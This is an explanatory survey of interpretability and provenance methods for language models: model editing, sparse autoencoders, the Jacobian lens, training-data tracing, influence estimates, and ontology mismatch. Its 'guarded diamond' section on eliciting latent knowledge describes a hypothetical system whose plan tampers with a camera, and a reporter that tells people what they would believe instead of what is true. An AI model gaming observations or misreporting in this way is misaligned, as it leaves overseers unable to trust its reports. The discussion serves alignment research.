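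On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing with ROME and 99.8% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so ROME's score alone is not evidence for the lookup table. But on a harder test with false statements, ROME's edits carried over to other wordings and did not affect other subjects, while rival methods achieved only one of the two.

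These tests don't check what follows from an edit. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France. Given a triple and a suitable axiom, a reasoner would derive the new country. ROME searches only for a vector that produces one new answer while preserving the model's general description of the subject, so the country may not change too. The edit also depends on the vector for "Space Needle", so it may not affect a question asking which towers are in Paris. Dies and colleagues cite research suggesting that revising one statement can affect related ones, but these effects aren't necessarily the logical consequences of the edit.

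Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found a stronger effect (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

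ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other models, editing methods and data. They also changed the task to resemble tracing, so that the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results then predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted it far better.

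The original paper partly answers this criticism. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well, which would explain why edits work in so many of them. Hase and colleagues also accept causal tracing as a reasonable way to study how models recall facts. But a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

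Later editing methods still rely on causal tracing. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three newer methods on a two-layer toy model. The researchers traced facts in the model, found larger effects in the first layer, and edited that layer. The tracing confirms that the toy model resembles larger ones in this respect but, given Hase and colleagues' results, doesn't show that the first layer is the best one to edit.

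### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its own categories from a large number of activations. In its simplest form, it turns an activation vector h into a much longer list f, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ·Σfᵢ. The first term penalises differences between h and its copy ĥ, and the second keeps nearly all the entries of f at zero. Each entry, called a *feature*, is ideally active for only one kind of content.

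Features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label. Suppose a feature is active for aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen. The labels "NSAIDs" and "painkillers sold without a prescription" both fit. To choose between them, the labeller can check whether the feature is also active for celecoxib, an NSAID that needs a prescription, or for paracetamol, a painkiller that is sold without one but is not an NSAID. A labeller who reads only the most active passages might never check either drug.

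An *attribution graph* connects the features that are active for one prompt. A program estimates how much a small change in one feature would change each later feature and the answer, and draws the strongest links. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and then answer Austin. Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs in 2025 to trace steps like these.

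Of these methods, attribution graphs come closest to explaining how a model derives an answer. But a link in the graph shows only that one feature influenced another in this case. It doesn't show that one step implies the next, as a justification would. The graph for a wrong answer could look as orderly as the graph for a right one.

The features in a graph can also depend on how people looked for them. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested an earlier finding that a model writing a rhyming poem chooses the rhyme word at the line break, before it writes the line. On small open models, changing the activations had much the same effect as in the original study. But none of the probes found the planned word at the line break, so the researchers claim to have reproduced only the effect, not the mechanism.

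The researchers also found that two ways of choosing features led to different conclusions. Searching for features whose output resembles the rhyme word found ones that become active just before the model writes that word, while attribution found features for planning. The original report did not give the strength of its changes or the starting probabilities, so the researchers had to work these out themselves. They left open whether the full result would appear in open models with more than 2.6 billion parameters.

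### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to write labels. Their method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens, starts from a matrix of derivatives. For each layer ℓ, the matrix records how a small change in the activation h_ℓ would change the activations of the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

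J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

They then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and apply the model's last step, which normally turns the final activations into scores for the next token. This gives a ranked list of the tokens that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a list amounts to an expectation over future outputs. If "aspirin" ranks high, the model is therefore ready to output that word, but the list doesn't show which claims about aspirin it would generate.

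In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers then measured how much of the activation pointed in the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

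On 50 questions with one hidden step, swaps of this kind produced the matching answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also tested whether one swap changes several conclusions together. When they replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, the model answered for China each time. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, rising to 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of numbers worst. The changes last for only one run of the model, but they provide the kind of test that ROME's evaluation lacked.

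Another experiment shows that information can be readable in a model without being used for the task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" for every task. After the researchers swapped this for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for the language would presumably have succeeded whether or not the model used the information.

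The lens can read only a small part of an activation. When Gurnee and colleagues extracted a vector for a whole concept, the readable part accounted for 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice. Swapping the readable parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. They also found that only a small fraction of a sparse autoencoder's features pointed in directions the lens can read. The other features mostly dealt with grammar and similar low-level matters.

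Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits:

- Each direction stands for a single token. They give the example of "prompt injection", which appears as two separate words, and "non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug" would presumably be scattered over even more.
- The result is a list without any structure. "Aspirin", "warfarin" and "bleeding" could appear together whether the model is about to warn P or to tell P not to worry.
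- Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and the first third of the layers gives little more than noise.
- Well-practised behaviour can bypass this part of the activations, so the researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring a model.

### Repeating the work on other models

Anthropic gave outside experts an advance draft and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated parts of the study with two colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and he considers the core claims replicated.

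His most serious doubt concerned the hidden steps. For example, a model asked to name the capital of the country that makes champagne might first identify France, then answer Paris. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping France for another country also swaps part of the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model went through France. Gurnee and colleagues responded with a further test, in which swapping the hidden step worked best about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model uses the step before it computes the answer. Nanda found this convincing for Claude.

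On Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and contained too many closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed altogether, and he thinks his team's mistakes or a weaker model could be the reason. Tests with several languages and with typing errors succeeded. He expects the lens to be good for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less good for confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

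*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reaches a similar view after using the lens on Minerva-7B. The researchers looked for prompts where the model seemed to hold information internally without stating it. The J-lens identified 25, and an older, simpler lens that skips the averaged matrix identified 21. They found the automatic verdicts on their causal tests unreliable, and concluded that the method is mainly useful for reading activations, not for changing behaviour.

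Some results may also depend on the type of model. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's count of the characters in a line is readable when someone asks for it, but not when the model only uses it to place a line break. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated this test on models that run the same layers several times and found the same difference in only one, Ouro.

### A labelled feature and an ontology class

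Both an ontology and a sparse autoencoder could contain an item labelled "NSAID", but the label means something different in each:

| | Class in an ontology | Feature in an autoencoder | Direction in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the label | The ontology's author | A person or a language model, after training | Nobody; it is a token in the model's vocabulary |
| What tests it | Experts on the subject, and a reasoner that looks for contradictions | New passages, and changes to the feature | Swaps and deletions |
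| What follows from it | Everything that the axioms entail | Nothing by logic; only measured effects | Nothing by logic; only measured effects |

A reasoner using P's ontology must classify every aspirin tablet as an NSAID. In a language model, the feature labelled "NSAID" may not be active when the one labelled "aspirin" is. Even if the two were active together in a million texts, that regularity could fail in the next one.

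One advantage of features over ontology classes is that they take part in the model's computation. If switching off a feature removes the warning to P, the feature matters for that warning, whatever its label. Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of effect by swapping between classes such as "city" and "country". A feature may also group drugs in a way that no class in the ontology does.

### Matching an answer to training text

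None of these methods shows where a model learned a fact. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by matching a model's output to its training text, which contains trillions of tokens. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), the search finds the longest passages of the output that also occur word for word in the training text. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. BM25 is a standard formula that favours documents sharing many words with the query, especially rare ones.

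The search is fast because it uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program compares it with the middle entry of the list, then repeats this on the half where the phrase would be. For a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

An exact match proves that the words were in the training text, but the matching document may not have caused the answer. "Aspirin is an NSAID" probably occurs in thousands of documents, and the model could have produced the same sentence if any one of them had been missing. The model may also have learned the fact from text that shares no words with its answer, such as a statement that acetylsalicylic acid belongs to the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs.

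The paper on code snippets measured how much such differences matter by searching for the source of code whose variables had been renamed. For extracts of 7 tokens, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, because short extracts rarely contain a renamed variable. For extracts of more than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than HST on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards ranking the true source near the top. Each renamed variable breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain also occur in many other documents.

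### Estimating influence

*Influence estimates* start from a causal question: how would the answer change if a certain document had not been in the training text? Training the model again without the document would give a direct answer, but doing so for each of billions of documents is impossible. A standard approximation estimates the result from the finished model. If L(q) is the model's error on an answer q, L(z) its error on a document z, and n the number of documents, then leaving out z would raise the error on q by roughly

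(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ is the direction of weight change that increases the error fastest, and the matrix H describes how the total error curves around the current weights. A document has a large influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. This method can find a page that uses only the name "acetylsalicylic acid", which a text search for "aspirin" would miss. But H has as many rows as the model has weights, so for large models the formula requires further approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely quite true of a language model.

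A more basic problem is that measuring each document's influence separately can miss the sources of a common fact. If a thousand leaflets state that aspirin is an NSAID, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero, even though together they may be the only reason the model knows the fact. A reasoner can compute which groups of statements an editor has to delete from an ontology to remove a conclusion, but testing every group of training documents would take far too long.

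All of these methods require access to the model, its training text, or both. Probes, causal tracing, autoencoders and the J-lens need a model's weights and activations, so outsiders can use them on open models such as Qwen but not on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues could study Claude because they had access to it at Anthropic. A text search needs the complete training text, and influence estimates need both the text and the weights. Many developers who release a model's weights keep its training text private, and those who sell access to closed models usually release neither. A pharmacist who wants to know where a commercial chatbot learned about aspirin can ask the chatbot, search the web for similar sentences, or ask the company.

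## When a model's concepts do not match the ontology's

A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about aspirin uses categories that people made, such as "NSAID". A researcher's probe for NSAIDs, the label on a feature and every triple in GPTKB also depend on such categories. Anyone who uses these methods assumes that the categories fit what the model has learned.

A model may use concepts that the ontology lacks. Suppose a hospital trains a model on millions of patient records to predict which patients will bleed. The best predictor may be some combination of age, kidney function and the timing of doses that no doctor has named. The model could use it to predict correctly that a patient will bleed, and still give true but unhelpful answers to every question a doctor can ask in the ontology's terms.

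### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses an imaginary vault holding a diamond to illustrate the problem. A *predictor* receives camera images and a possible plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good. But the video looks just as good if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

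A possible remedy is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The argument that this can fail has four steps:

- The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards.
- People can write reliable training answers only for cases they understand.
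- Two different reporters give the right answer in all those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe.
- Neither makes an error in training, so training could produce either one.

| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | "It is there" | "It is there" |
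| A robber takes it in full view | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A robber takes it, and the camera shows an old picture | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, and people who see only the video would label that case wrongly. Adding it to the training set would therefore favour the simulator.

The first step is more convincing for the camera than for the diamond. If the camera will show an old picture, the predictor can predict the video correctly without working out what happens to the diamond. It would be safer to ask whether the camera shows what is happening.

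A language model could easily act as a human simulator, since people wrote most of its training text. Christiano and colleagues warn that if models become harder to understand as they improve, it will become less clear whether they are stating their own beliefs or predicting what a person would say. Both approaches would give the same answer to "Is aspirin an NSAID?" but different answers to a question that most doctors get wrong.

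### Attempts to favour the translator

The report first considers improving the training answers. One person could secretly operate the vault and then record what happened. Training on those records would penalise a reporter that gives the answers a deceived observer would give. But a reporter that makes the best use of human knowledge would still pass, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process that also explains it. People could even adopt the predictor's picture of the world, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

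The other approach is to penalise some property of the simulator during training:

| Penalty on | Why it might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex still |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Human-style reasoning may be cheap for the training cases |
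| Use of the final predicted video | The translator needs the diamond, not the picture of it | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |

Christiano and colleagues found the objection to the second penalty less decisive than the earlier objections, and left open whether a clever choice of training cases could overcome it. Others proposed rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center replied in *ELK prize results* that a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

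These objections come from a deliberately strict method, in which researchers reject a proposal as soon as someone can describe one plausible case where it fails. The cases assume that people and predictors both reason with tidy networks of linked variables, though Christiano and colleagues accept that real models are messier. The objections therefore show that nobody had a guaranteed method, but not how often reporters would mislead us. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations may or may not come up in practice.

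### From a new ontology to an old one

Some translations are easy. A person may think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "abroad", while the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space. A program can search all the points for the diamond and choose the matching phrase.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, worked through a case where the two ontologies disagree about what exists. An agent believes that a corridor has four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and φ translates new states into old ones, the agent can value a new state s by

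U(φ(s))

To find φ, de Blanc also looked for a translation in the other direction. If a program translates a state from either ontology into the other, predicts the effect of a step left or right, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would without translating. The agent's observations should match too.

The best result maps the two ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. The second and fourth places map to the old second and third, and the middle place maps to each of these with a probability of about one half. The goal carries over because only the right-hand end has any value.

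De Blanc describes translating from the new ontology to the old one and back as close to no change, but in the published figures the middle place maps back to itself only 28% of the time. Someone who receives reports in the four-place ontology gets correct answers about the goal but never learns that a fifth place exists.

The method also needs a full list of each ontology's states and of how actions change them. Nobody has such a list for a language model. De Blanc also describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

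### Do different learners reach the same concepts?

Translation would be much easier if people and machines tended to form the same concepts. Under John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, they often should. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, summarizes it as the claim that some compact descriptions of the world are so useful for prediction that a wide variety of systems will arrive at them. "NSAID" could be one such description, since anyone who wants to predict what these drugs do has a reason to group them.

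*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the weaker claim that learners may develop similar concepts because they had similar tasks and surroundings, just as sharks and dolphins look alike because they faced similar pressures. The similarity could disappear with a different architecture or kind of training.

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. To compare two models, the researchers took each item in a collection, found the k items with the most similar vectors in each model, and computed the share of these neighbours that the models had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks also agreed more with one another. The researchers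 then gave Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

They explain this with an idealised world in which certain learners end up with a similarity between two events a and b of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. This number is high if a and b occur together more often than chance would produce. If pictures and sentences both recorded events completely, the probabilities would be the same for both, and so would the similarities. Real captions leave things out, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions did increase the agreement.

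The agreement between language and vision reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that on average fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours were the same in both. This is still far above chance, since random neighbours among 1,000 items would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. They add that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and that developers who want human-like AI may be causing some of the agreement.

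Later work has weakened the case. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only with this way of counting neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) as a reason to think that part of the agreement comes from spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' vectors align but rejects the explanation. It argues that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation.

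Two models could agree perfectly on each concept's neighbours and still draw class boundaries differently. Both could place aspirin close to ibuprofen and paracetamol, for example, while only one groups aspirin with ibuprofen in a class that excludes paracetamol.

### WordNet's hierarchy in a model's vectors

Classes and subclasses allow a more direct test. WordNet is a database that arranges words by meaning, with "bird" below "animal". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the open model families Gemma and Llama 3.

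They found that alternatives such as "bird", "fish" and "mammal" form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. They also found right angles between levels of the hierarchy. Roughly,

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

so the step from "animal" to "bird" adds detail without making the vector point any more or less towards "animal".

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that both patterns occur practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. A simplified calculation shows how the right angles can arise without any knowledge. If every word has a random vector of length 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions, any two vectors are almost at right angles, so their product is close to 0. If a group's vector is the average of its n words' vectors, and a subgroup's vector is the average of k of those, the product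 of the two averages is about k/(n·k) = 1/n. The product of the group's average with itself is also about n/n² = 1/n, so the equation above approximately holds for any group, even an arbitrary one such as "aspirin, Tuesday, Norway".

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers evidence that is less likely to arise by chance. It uses how often words appear near one another to predict that the directions in which word vectors vary most will separate WordNet's broad branches, and that directions with less variation will separate the finer ones. The pattern appeared in both language models and word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector. The paper concludes that the hierarchy is real and robust but doesn't require exact right angles.

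A hierarchy that comes from co-occurrence reflects how people write. Texts about headaches mention aspirin next to paracetamol, so aspirin's position among a model's vectors may reflect its uses as much as its drug class. The geometry also doesn't show that a model relies on these classes when it answers. Showing this requires a test like Zhang and colleagues' swaps of class information, which only partly succeeded.

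### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to look for concepts that a machine has and people lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network, although it had never seen a human game. This is good evidence that its concepts partly converged with human ones.

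Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those for human games spanned 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games do not.

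To find candidate concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line that it had also considered. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the better and the worse line. For plans that avoid something, the sign is reversed. Each candidate then had to pass two filters:

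- It had to be teachable. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on a few positions that fit the concept, and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- It had to be new. The directions from AlphaZero's games had to reproduce the vector better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

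| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

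Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because whole-number gains with this pattern and average would give at least 0.3. The improvement is probably real but less certain than reported.

The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied other difficult puzzles would have helped to test these explanations. The researchers did make such a comparison with an earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random ones.

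Schut and colleagues never gave the grandmasters a name or definition for any concept. They describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. A chess ontology with classes for sacrifices and weak pawns could describe each move in the bishop puzzle and still have no class for what that puzzle shares with others illustrating the same concept. We can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that another network could learn quickly.

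### "No violation" without the right terms

The hospital's ontology has the same limitation. Suppose the model advises a change to P's treatment because P belongs to its unnamed high-risk group. A program translates the advice into triples about drugs and doses, the only terms the ontology offers. The reasoner finds no contradiction and reports "no violation", although the triples leave out the reason for the advice. Unlike the query errors that passed the checks on UniProt, this translation cannot be corrected until somebody adds a class to the ontology.

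A checker can reduce the danger by using a third verdict, "cannot express this", and by listing whatever the translation left out. Orzechowski and colleagues' results show that undeclared terms are a poor sign of error, so the checker should present them as a limit on its coverage. It can still list only what the model put into words. A human simulator would explain its advice in familiar terms that all translate, so the checker would find no omissions to list.

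The hospital can look for missing concepts without relying on the model's explanations. It can build the best predictor of bleeding it can from the ontology's terms alone, then compare that predictor's forecasts with the model's on patients whose outcomes are known. If the model is clearly more accurate, it may be using something the ontology cannot describe, or it may only be combining the known factors better. Doctors could then study the patients on whom the two forecasts differ most and decide whether those patients share a feature worth naming.
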